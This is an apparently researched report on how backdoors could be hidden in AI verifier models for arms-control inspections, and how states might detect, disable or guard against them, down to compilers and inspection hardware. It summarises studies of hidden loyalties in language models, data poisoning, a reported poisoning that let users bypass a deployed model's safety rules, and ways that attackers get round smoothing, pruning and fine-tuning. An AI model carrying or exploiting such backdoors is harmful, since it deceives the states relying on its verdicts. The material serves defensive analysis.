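Auditors can also look for a hidden aim by talking to a language model themselves or having another AI system do so. They may ask it directly about its loyalties, write the opening words of its answer to make a confession more likely, or stage situations in which it might reveal the aim. This requires only black-box access and no guess about the form of the trigger, but it works only if the auditors happen to create a situation that activates the behaviour.

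In a 2025 blind experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model with a hidden objective, and others with different levels of access to the model tried to identify the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that interpret the model's internal activations could recover the objective, but questioning the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

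A May 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger tested audits of language models with a secret loyalty to one politician. Five standard black-box techniques never revealed the loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, and even then succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

A relying state would be in the better of these two positions, because it already knows whose interests to suspect. A low success rate per attempt also matters less if the auditors can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 30 attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. But many combinations of model and technique produced no successes in 30 attempts, even when the auditors knew the politician, so more attempts might not have helped. Auditors also can't interview a verifier model that takes in sensor readings and returns one of two labels.

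### Reading the training data

If the relying state has the training data, it can search it for poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though its ratings became less precise as the share fell. Their audits of the trained models did no better than before, so inspecting the data worked better for this kind of backdoor.

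However, an attack can poison far less than 3% of the data. In the joint dataset described earlier, only one in 310,000 of a rival's documents is poisoned, so a monitor would have to read every document. Even if it wrongly flagged only one document in 10,000, it would flag 31 clean documents for every poisoned one.

Reading examples one at a time also works only if a poisoned example looks wrong. In one type of attack on image classifiers, known since 2018, every poisoned picture has a correct label and no visible trace of the trigger. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) therefore want developers to keep auditable records of where their data came from, in addition to filtering its content. They consider both data auditing and model auditing badly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will change that.

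### Why a 1% false alarm rate would not settle a dispute

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and falsely flags 1% of honest ones. The relying state runs it on the verifier model its rival supplied, and the detector flags the model. How likely is it that the model has a backdoor?

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test. Neutral states might think that one training state in 100 would plant a backdoor. If they were right, 10 out of 1,000 models would have one, and the detector would flag 9 of those. It would also flag about 10 of the 990 models without one. Slightly less than half of the flagged models would therefore have a backdoor, and the neutral states would have good reason not to take sides.

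The relying state may have initially put the chance of a backdoor at 50%. Then 500 of the 1,000 models would have one, and the detector would flag 450 of them along with 5 honest models. A flag would make the relying state 99% sure that its rival had cheated. Both calculations are correct, and the two parties disagree about the result because they started with different estimates of the chance of a backdoor.

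If the detector flagged nothing, the relying state would still put the chance of a backdoor at 9%, because the detector misses one backdoored model in ten. The neutral states' estimate would fall to 0.1%.

If the states were inspecting 1,000 items, they could compare the number of alarms with the number they expected, but here they have only one model. Running the same detector again will usually give the same answer, and running different detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If the relying state tries 20 detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a model with no backdoor has an 18% chance of setting off at least one. The states would have to agree beforehand which detectors to use and how many alarms count as a failure.

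A training state with its own copy of the agreed detector could game it by making backdoored models until one passed, which would take about ten tries if the detector catches 90% of them. An honest training state would also test its model in advance and replace it if it raised a false alarm. Every model delivered would then pass, so the relying state would learn nothing from the result. The relying state could prevent this by keeping its detector secret, but then no third party could check the alarm.

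The examiner would also find it hard to confirm that the false alarm rate is 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would require testing about 300 backdoor-free models of the same type without a single alarm. TrojAI's largest test set had 504 models, about half of them clean. Two states could train 300 small networks for this test, but could hardly train 300 large language models.

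A working trigger would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a detector's alarm, because anyone with access to the model could test it. The state that trained the model could still claim the trigger was an adversarial example or a shortcut the model had learned naturally. The best reply from the state relying on the model would be to train networks without backdoors by the agreed procedure and show that the trigger fails on all of them.

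### Accusations against deployed models

States have started to accuse each other over AI products. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Alibaba then banned Claude internally.

Claude is the name of both a family of language models and the software built around them, and Xiao does not say which had the alleged backdoor or what evidence there was. Vulnerability databases usually deal with software, where engineers can demonstrate a backdoor by reading the code or watching what the program sends over the network. To demonstrate one in a model's weights, they would have to rely on the methods above. Banning the product is a sensible precaution in either case, but it does not show that anyone found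 a backdoor in the model.

Xiao describes US precautions but does not report that anyone found a backdoor in a particular model. US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and the government has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Policymakers in Washington have also debated whether Chinese companies copied the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, but that is a separate intellectual property complaint.

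The clearest reported backdoor in a deployed model from either country was in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, but the developer did not plant it. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. This later let users get around the model's safety rules. If a relying state found a similar trigger in a verifier model trained partly on public text, it would have good reason to reject the model but could not conclude that its rival had planted the trigger.

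## Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A relying state that cannot tell whether a verifier model has a backdoor can still try to make any backdoor useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) borrows a comparison from Or Zamir, a coauthor of the first proof that backdoors can be undetectable: washing one's hands removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. A treaty could require the same treatment for every model, so neither state would have to accuse the other. The relying state also doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger rule, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem.

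### Averaging over noisy copies

The simplest treatment is *randomised smoothing*. The relying state makes many copies of an item's readings, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and averages the verdicts. If "compliant" counts as +1 and "violation" as −1, the average is a score between −1 and +1, and its sign gives the final verdict.

This defeats the crude twelve-digit backdoor in the running example. If the noise scrambles the last digits, only about one copy in 10^12 will still have the right ones, and the rest will get the honest verdict. A signature hidden in the last digits fails for the same reason.

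Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the backdoor works. Let h̃(x) be the average of h(x + t), where every entry of t is normal noise with standard deviation σ. Then for any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 3.84 · ‖x − y‖ / σ

where ‖x − y‖ is the length of the difference between them and 3.84 is e√2. A trigger that is short compared with σ therefore can't change the score much. This bound assumes nothing about h, so it holds even if an adversary built the network. The price is a loss of accuracy:

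average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

Here d is the number of readings, and L is the most the true score can change per unit of length. This second bound also assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region.

Suppose the network takes 10,000 readings, and turning a clear violation into a clearly compliant item requires a change of length at least 2,000, or about 20 units per reading. Then L is 2/2,000 = 0.001. The table shows the two bounds for a violation with a smoothed score of −0.9. A trigger would have to raise that score above zero.

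| Noise σ | Trigger length up to which the verdict is safe | Most that smoothing can add to the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 86 | 20 | 17 |

The key in the earlier cosine backdoor example has a length of 20, so only the last row covers it. But that row's error bound of 17 doesn't guarantee any accuracy, because the average error can never exceed 2. The first bound is pessimistic, since a direct calculation for normal noise gives a constant of about 0.8 instead of 3.84. With the smaller constant, the relying state could cover the same key with σ = 18, but the bound on the added error would be 3.6, which is still too large to be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a user can safely try smoothing and measure the accuracy, because the protection against short triggers holds whatever the accuracy turns out to be. Based on earlier experiments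 on adversarial examples, they expect some ordinary networks to stay accurate.

The bigger weakness is that the training state chooses the trigger's length, and can plan for a longer one if it knows σ. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor could also make the model useless on ordinary items. The cosine backdoor seems to be such a case. Adding its key to any readings, including each noisy copy, reverses the verdict, so h̃(x + bk) ≈ −h̃(x) whatever σ is. More noise only pushes both scores towards zero. At σ = 86, every item's score would lie between about −0.45 and 0.45.

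A training state can also get around smoothing by corrupting a whole neighbourhood of inputs, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain. With 10,000 readings and σ = 0.5, the noise in each copy has a length of about 50. A model that clears everything within 52 of some secret point will clear nearly all the noisy copies of an item at that point. If two ordinary items typically differ by 10 units per reading, they are about 1,000 apart, so a test on ordinary items would almost certainly never enter the region. The training state would build its decoys to give readings close to the secret point. Keeping σ secret would help little, because the region could be several times larger and still contain no ordinary items.

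### Never showing the model the suspicious item

Smoothing fails here because it relies on the model's answers for inputs close to the suspicious one, and the state that trained the model may control all of those answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose querying the model on random inputs instead and using its answers to work out the answer for the suspicious input. This technique, called *random self-reduction*, dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to get correct results from programs with bugs.

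Suppose a verifier model estimates the mass of uranium in an item from two readings, a and b, each between 0 and 10, and the true mass is 0.5a + b kilograms. The host presents an item with readings (8, 4), so the true mass is 8 kg, but a backdoor makes the model output 2 kg. The relying state queries the model at two other points instead of (8, 4). The first is random, say (2, 2), and the second is on the line between the first and the item, say the midpoint (5, 3). The model outputs 3 kg and 5.5 kg. The estimate rises by 2.5 kg over the first half of the line, so it should rise by another 2.5 kg over the second half, which gives the correct mass of 8 kg.

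The relying state repeats this with new random lines and takes the median, so a few wrong answers do no harm. The training state can't make most answers wrong, because each point on its own looks like a random ordinary item, and a model that was often wrong on such items would fail an accuracy test. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give this as the reason the method protects even a single targeted input, which smoothing can't guarantee.

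The second point must be chosen carefully, because it has to be as random as the first. With many readings, nearly all the volume of a region lies close to its edge. In a ball with 100 dimensions, for example, the inner 90% of the radius contains only 0.003% of the volume. The two points therefore tend to be near each other and far from the item, so extending the line to the item magnifies any error in the model's answers.

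Under the theorem for linear functions, the magnification can be as high as 20n, where n is the number of readings. To get an estimate within δ of the truth, the relying state needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of random inputs. With 10,000 readings and a tolerance of half a kilogram, the model would have to be accurate to within 2.5 milligrams, a precision no neutron detector could support. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the magnification to roughly n^0.9, which is only about 2.5 times better for 10,000 readings. The refined version also stops the training state from biasing the estimate in one direction. In the basic version, the training state can put the estimate anywhere within the margin of error, which matters for an item near a legal limit.

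The method takes a modest number of queries. To guarantee a failure probability below one in 100 million, it has to query the model along 6,400 lines, which takes at most 12,800 queries per item, however many readings there are. The basic method needs no labelled items, whereas fitting a linear rule from scratch takes about as many labelled items as there are readings. It also needs only black-box access, so it would work on a sealed model that accepts made-up inputs, but the model has to output a number. If the treaty allows only a yes or no, to protect the host's secrets, the sealed device would have to do the whole calculation itself.

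If the rule is a polynomial of degree k, the relying state asks about k + 1 points on each line, and the magnification grows to around (nk²)^k. For n = 10,000 readings and k = 2, it is more than a billion. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that similar growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

### Rebuilding the whole model from queries

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean an entire model at once when the inputs are n yes-or-no bits. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, every function of the bits is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the bits. The method works when the true rule is close to one in which every parity that matters has a weight of at least some threshold τ. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the suspect model and lists the parities with large weights in it. Because the model is close to the true rule, the list is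 the same whatever backdoor the model has. The relying state then discards the model and re-estimates the weights of the listed parities from its own labelled items. The training state has almost no influence on the result, even under a strict measure, total variation distance.

The theorem applies only to very accurate models, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)². If a decision tree with five questions describes the true rule, τ can be as low as 1/16, in which case the model can be wrong on at most one input in 37,000. Even if the true rule depends on a single bit, the limit is 0.7%. The model in the running example, with 2% false alarms and 5% missed violations, is too inaccurate for the theorem to apply.

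The method is most useful when learning from scratch would be very slow. For a rule that depends on about log₂ n of the n bits, cleaning takes polynomial time, while computer scientists conjecture that learning the rule from random examples takes longer. But if n is 1,024 and the rule depends on ten bits, the method allows the suspect model to be wrong on only about one input in 38 million, which an honest trainer would struggle to achieve.

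One important reason these theorems suit a treaty is that they allow the training state to choose the suspicious item, whereas the defence by Christiano and colleagues needs a random trigger. Their security assumption concerns only the true rule and the distribution of ordinary inputs, which are supposed to come from nature. The assumption is less safe when the training state supplies some of the labelled items, since a false label would go straight into the rebuilt model.

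The assumption also excludes most tasks neural networks are used for. If neutron counts followed a linear rule, the two states could write it down and would not need a network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can beat retraining in general, because when a rule has no structure, each query reveals one label and nothing about the others. They leave open whether such a method could work for broader types of rule that are common in real data. The MIT course was still teaching the idea in 2026, under the slogan "get rid of the backdoor anyway", but no extension to ordinary deep networks seems to have appeared since the paper.

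### Changing the weights

With white-box access and enough computing power, the relying state can train a new network from scratch with its own random numbers. This removes any backdoor that came from tampered random numbers or edited weights, but a backdoor from poisoned examples will come back if the state reuses the data. Retraining is practical for a network that classifies sensor readings. However, the relying state then becomes the training state, and its rival has to wonder whether the new network contains a backdoor. Any lighter treatment that changes the weights has the same problem. Smoothing and random self-reduction avoid it, because both states can repeat the calculation with the same random numbers.

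Fine-tuning, which trains the existing network a little further on clean data, takes less computation but is much less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature backdoor can withstand gradient descent. Retraining only the layers that the agreed procedure trains does not remove the cosine or collision backdoor, because both are in the random layer. The relying state would have to change that layer as well, and nobody has proved whether the backdoors can survive this.

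*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) describes removing backdoors from large models by fine-tuning as costly and often harmful to unrelated abilities. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived three kinds of safety training, which is another reason not to rely on fine-tuning. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula (2025) considers repairing a finished model harder than catching poisoned data before training.

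Pruning deletes parts of the network. A common version, fine-pruning, removes the parts that stay inactive on clean inputs, assuming the backdoor is among them, and then fine-tunes the rest. It should work against a simple signature check, because the unit that signals a valid signature stays inactive on clean inputs. It works badly against a backdoor that uses parts the network also needs for its normal task, like the one by Eggen and colleagues. That backdoor withstood defences including fine-pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them. Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, similarly found that some removal methods became much less effective when the attack operated on the network's deeper features.

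Rounding the weights can even switch a backdoor on. Engineers often round weights to fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, a step called quantisation. Yang describes backdoors that stay dormant until the weights are rounded, so cleaning the original model doesn't remove them. Two states should therefore clean and test the exact version that will run in the inspection device. Methods designed for these backdoors are hard to extend to ordinary ones, and Yang concludes that no universal defence exists yet.

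Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one's answers. It looks more promising than fine-tuning, at least against the signature backdoor. Nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and honest models differ, so training on the backdoored model's answers will almost certainly produce the same copy as training on the honest model's. That copy contains no signature check. The relying state needs many inputs but no labels, which is useful when only its rival knows what real warheads contain. Distillation may not remove a poisoned backdoor with a broad trigger, such as an unusual ratio between two readings, because some of the inputs used for copying may have that ratio. The new network would then learn the false verdict too. A distilled copy would also repeat the original's ordinary errors and probably add some of its own.

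### Keeping triggers out of the measurements

A backdoor is harmless if the training state can't get a trigger to the model. In an inspection, a trigger could enter through the item, the container, the sensor or the file of readings. The file is the most dangerous because the state that writes it controls every digit. If the relying state brings the sensors and records the data itself, its rival can introduce a trigger only through physical objects. A weld or a patch of shielding on a container could still serve as a trigger, as a tattoo does in Amula's example for face recognition.

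Sensor noise destroys triggers that depend on exact digits, but not those spread thinly over many readings. Suppose each of the 1,024 detectors in the Chinese grid counts about 100 neutrons, give or take 10. A secret pattern raises the expected count by 2 in half of the detectors and lowers it by 2 in the others, a change too small to notice in any single detector. A model that contains the pattern can add up all the deviations, reversing the sign for detectors where the pattern lowers the count. For a marked item, the total would average about 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 320. If counting noise is the only other source of variation, a trigger threshold of five standard deviations would catch about 92% of marked items and only one unmarked item in 3.5 million.

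Coarser measurements weaken the backdoor's signal if the training state can't plan for them. The relying state could replace each count with the average over a block of 16 neighbouring detectors. A random pattern mostly cancels out within a block, so the signal in this example falls from 6.4 standard deviations to about 1.6. But if the training state knows the blocks in advance, it can give all 16 detectors in a block the same sign and keep the signal at full strength. The relying state should therefore choose the blocks at random after receiving the model, and check that the model still works on the coarser data.

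Masking the warhead, as the Chinese plate does, removes detail but also lets the host choose a secret pattern, which could be a trigger. Letting the inspector pick one of ten patterns prepared by the host would not help, because all ten could be triggers. A second plate that the inspector fills at random might scramble the host's pattern, but it would also weaken the signal. The inspector could also turn the item to a random angle or move it into a neutral container. These steps take little effort and remove triggers that depend on position or packaging.

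Random selection is more useful after the model has given its verdicts than before, because the training state can put triggers on all 20 of its violations in advance. In the running example, the model clears about 980 of the 1,000 items, including the 20 violations with triggers. If the inspectors pick 100 of the cleared items at random and check them with a slower method that doesn't use the model, they have an 89% chance of including at least one violation. This works against any backdoor, if such a method exists and the host accepts it for a tenth of its items.

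### Documents written by the inspected state

A model that reads declarations, like the one sketched for the Biological Weapons Convention, is much harder to protect, because the inspected state chooses every character. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax return where the trigger is how an address is spelled, "133 East 64th Street" or "133 E 64th St." Each such choice can carry at least one bit, so 128 of them are enough for a 128-bit signature, and a 20-page declaration offers far more such choices. A volume between 1,000 and 2,000 litres, given to a tenth of a litre, can carry 13 bits.

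The states can remove most of this freedom by rewriting documents into a fixed form before the model reads them. Simple rules can standardise addresses, dates and spelling, round figures to agreed steps, and replace free text with a choice from a list. Both states can run the same rules and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's software. Replacing the names of laboratories with numbers would also protect a state from a backdoor that raises a false alarm whenever a document names one of that state's laboratories.

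The states could have a second language model paraphrase the passages that will not fit into a form. This should erase triggers based on spelling or sentence structure, but it would keep those based on meaning. If the trigger is a claim that a laboratory studies a certain rare cattle disease, an accurate paraphrase will repeat the claim. The model may also change a fact by mistake, which would give the inspected state grounds to dispute the verdict, and it could have its own backdoor.

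The other treatments also suit sensor readings better than text. Small random changes to a neutron count don't change its meaning, but deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Random self-reduction requires randomly drawn ordinary inputs and a simple true rule, but nobody knows how to draw a random declaration or write down the rule for judging one. Most states could retrain a small classifier, but *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* notes that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind many current systems, are too big to retrain for safety.

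A relying state might still use its rival's language model to choose which declarations its analysts read first. A trigger could keep a document off that list, so the analysts would also need to read a random sample of the rest. They would have to judge those documents without the model's help, and a well-written false declaration might deceive them too.

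## Checking the machine that runs the verifier

A verifier model with clean weights can still give false verdicts if someone has tampered with the machine that runs it. The weights are only a file of numbers. Producing a verdict also requires a sensor to supply readings of the item, a program to combine them with the weights, and a chip to run the program. In the running example, one extra line in the program, which examining the weights would not reveal, could change every "violation" to "compliant" between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of an inspection.

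The state under inspection (the host) has the best opportunity to tamper with the machine, because the machine is in the host's building and measures objects the host has good reason to keep secret.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

People who read a program's source code can still miss a backdoor, because computers run the instructions that a compiler makes from that code. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's.

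The trick works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, which programmers write as \v. At first, the compiler's source has to state that \v means character number 11. Once that version is installed, the programmers can replace the 11 in the source with \v, since the installed compiler already turns \v into 11. The source no longer contains the number, but every later version compiled this way still turns \v into 11.

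A compiler can inherit a backdoor in the same way:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him.
2. He added another change, which detected when the compiler was compiling itself and put both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result, and restored the clean source.

From then on, anyone who recompiled the compiler from its clean source got a backdoored compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson successfully used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. A compiler could likewise insert a backdoor into the program that runs a verifier model by looking for the line that displays the verdict.

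### Compiling twice

Wheeler's answer is a test he credits to Henry Spencer, who posted the idea in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T another compiler with a separate origin.

1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, something such as a time stamp may vary between runs, and the tester has to fix that before going on.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as s prescribes.
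3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is an honest translation of s, then A and B behave alike, so they turn the same source into the same output and C is identical to A. If A has a hidden addition, the addition can't get into C, because A takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so the two files will differ. The test still works if T has a backdoor of its own, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect the compilation of s.

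This suits rivals well, because the relying state can use a compiler from its own laboratories as T. A backdoor in A would go undetected only if that compiler helped to hide it. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, and explains that it extends to all the software on a machine, including the startup code, if one treats the whole collection as A.

A match shows only that the compiled program corresponds to its source. People can then read the source for backdoors, but they can't read a weights file the same way, so the test wouldn't expose a backdoor in the weights. A bug could also be in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, and Thompson warned that a well-installed one would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler recommends running the test on different hardware, but that checks only the program, so the processor in the inspection device could still be faulty.

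### Information barriers and the last private look

Arms control specialists have worked on the same problem in radiation detectors since around 1990. Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a researcher as saying that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants one.

*Certification* is how the host becomes confident that a device is safe and leaks no secrets. *Authentication* is how the inspector becomes confident that the device gives true results and that nobody has tampered with it. An information barrier shows only a yes or a no, which makes certification easier but authentication harder. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, add that each side will want to be the last to examine the device in private, but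 only one can be.

New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, mostly avoided the difficulty. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes its rules for equipment that the inspectors supplied. The host received the equipment 30 days before an inspection, could partly dismantle it for eight hours with an inspector watching, and stored it between uses. Inspectors authenticated it mainly by checking that the neutron counter responded to a test source. This check was probably enough for counters used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

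Britain and Norway tried something more ambitious in December 2010, a mock inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with British hosts and Norwegian inspectors. According to UK government slides (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment, and in return agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the hosts would not discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge the seals or the radiation detector. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out a faked measurement, and they never worked out a suitable inspection strategy.

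Norway and the United Kingdom had also been designing an information barrier together since 2007. They began with cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material, which, according to the UK government, let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold. The team tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams, then improved the calculation and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries still did not know how to interpret its yes-or-no result for an unknown object in a working facility.

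Later exercises have not settled the matter. Beginning in 2013, students from six countries, including Russia and the United States, took part in exercises on what gives people confidence in an inspection. Vavrek and colleagues mention the 2020 LETTERPRESS exercise, which they say dealt more with verification than with authentication, and a 2022 Data Authentication Demonstration, but they still call authentication an open problem.

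### Electronics simple enough to inspect

Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of research had produced no viable information barrier, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Designers praised simplicity but used complicated parts, as in one American prototype that ran Windows XP.

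Kütt and Glaser based their inspection device on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors. Modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Its makers are also unlikely to have hidden a switch in it to defeat an inspection device designed forty years later. The prototype, an Apple IIe with two added circuit cards, records about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them into twelve energy ranges and compares the totals with those of a reference object. A measurement takes two or three minutes at the count rate Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection.

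Such a machine could run only a small verifier model. A network with 1,024 input readings and 32 hidden units has about 33,000 weights. At one byte each, they would fill half the memory that a 6502 can address. If each multiplication took 200 clock cycles, the processor, running at one million cycles a second, would take about seven seconds to reach a verdict. A network of this size may be too small to recognise a warhead. A language model with 13 billion parameters would need about a month for each token, even with unlimited memory.

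In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) object that a vintage computer still has software that someone must authenticate. They also say that all digital platforms have parts less than a micron across that nobody can test individually, which seems too strong for a chip with eight-micron features. Their own barrier has no processor, only about 500 ordinary components such as resistors and transistors, each roughly a centimetre in size, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive within chosen time windows after each pulse from a source. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one window and few in another, so the ratio of the two counts shows how much uranium-235 is in the beam's path.

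The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues used data from only two days because the neutron source was unstable on others. They acknowledge that someone could still swap a component, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the cables or the neutron source. The circuit can also only make fixed comparisons of counts. A network with 33,000 weights built from parts this size would no longer be simple enough to inspect easily.

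### Replaying random tests

Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the whole device for tampering instead of inspecting each part. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the outputs. After the inspection, the inspector takes it back and repeats the series. Radioactive decay is random, so the outputs never match exactly, but a large enough difference suggests tampering. This is a form of *differential fuzz testing*, a method programmers use to find bugs by feeding two versions of a program the same random inputs.

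They tried it on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer, with two attacks. Both replaced functions in a widely used software library and left the measurement program unchanged, so a check of that program's code would have found nothing.

One attack duplicated 10% of the gamma rays during the hour of the inspection, to hide the removal of 10% of a weapon's material. The tests set the computer's clock at random, and it fell within that hour in about a third of them. The replay raised an alarm in 38 of 100 measurements on the compromised device and in none on the clean one. The other attack added or deleted counts to bring the total close to an expected value. The replay raised an alarm in 70 of 100 measurements of this attack, but Vavrek and colleagues had to double the alarm threshold for the test, probably because the detector's surroundings had changed. Even then, the replay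 appears to have raised one false alarm on the clean device.

Both attacks were easy to trigger, but Vavrek and colleagues concede that malicious code could wait until it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Tests with a caesium source would then never activate it. They also expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, which reveal only one to six bits per measurement.

A digital network is easier to test than a gamma-ray detector in one respect, because the same recorded readings should give exactly the same output every time. If tampering changed the verdict on 1% of random inputs, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of revealing it. But random tests would miss a signature check in the machine, just as they would miss one in the model. Replaying the readings also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start, because it would already have been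 there when the inspector recorded the baseline.

### Picking one device out of ten

Random selection lets inspectors check a device they are not allowed to open. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units. The inspectors pick one at random to use in the inspection and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one unit, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of picking it and missing the tampering. If the host has tampered with two or more, at least one will be among the nine they take apart.

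MacArthur and colleagues build a procedure on this idea. The states design the device together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors then choose one copy to use and at least one to take home, and both sides seal the rest as spares. The host has examined the copy in use, but did not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose. Someone has to guard the devices throughout, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can become cumbersome and expensive. Taking home only one copy gives much weaker protection. If the host tampered with five of ten copies, there would be a 28% chance that the inspectors used a bad one and took home a good one.

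The roles can be reversed to protect the host's secrets. In a scheme that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply n copies, the host destroys all but two while checking them, and the inspection uses the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of undetected tampering at 2/[n(n−1)], or one in 45 for ten copies. That is the chance that, if two copies are bad, both remain. A single bad copy among ten would remain one time in five, so the formula only holds if cheating requires both remaining copies to be bad or if comparing them would expose a single bad one.

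All of this assumes that people can recognise tampering when they take a device apart. Kowitt and colleagues say that current methods cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres. Dismantling nine units of such a chip may therefore fail to reveal tampering.

Random selection does not protect against a backdoor in the weights. All ten units contain the same file, so whichever one the inspectors pick will have the backdoor. When they take the other nine apart, they will find exact copies of the agreed weights. Asking the training state for ten separately trained models would not help either, because it could put a backdoor in each of them and the inspectors have no way to recognise one in the nine they examine.

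### Comparing warheads without recording their shape

For some treaty questions, physical measurements can replace most of the electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to compare an object with a reference warhead without revealing the design of either. The method uses bubble detectors like those in the later Chinese proposal.

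Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it and 700 behind the reference warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detector to enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles. If the inspected object is identical to the reference, it lets through enough neutrons to make another 700, for a total of 1,200. The host does this for every detector in the array, with a different starting number for each. Apart from random noise, a genuine warhead then gives 1,200 everywhere, the same result the inspector would have seen with no object there. An object with a different shape or composition leaves a visible pattern.

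The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference. Suppose there are ten objects, and the host has replaced all nine except the reference with fakes, each with a matching set of detectors. The fraud is certain to work only if the one honest set ends up with the reference, a chance of one in ten. If a mismatched set has a 10% chance of passing anyway, the host escapes with probability

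1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

Five rounds with fresh detectors would reduce that to about one in 4,000. Repetition helps here because the inspector makes a new, independent random choice each time. If the host cheats, a mismatch can also reveal part of what it wanted to hide.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with blocks of aluminium and steel and seven detectors. An object identical to the reference passed, and they could distinguish significantly different objects from it. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested a neutron imager based on the same principle (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, 2025). Over twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rates they checked agreed with their model's predictions.

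Like any comparison with a template, this works only for known designs and needs a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from a missile the inspectors choose.

| Treaty question | Possible method | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this warhead the same as an accepted one? | Zero-knowledge comparison | The reference warhead and the custody of the detectors |
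| Is the plutonium above an agreed grade? | Information barrier with a fixed threshold | The sensor and some simple electronics |
| Does this container hold a warhead of any design? | A learned classifier, unless the states can agree on a simple threshold | The sensor, the machine and the weights |
| Do these documents fit a permitted biological programme? | Human analysts or a learned model | The documents and, if the states use a model, its weights |

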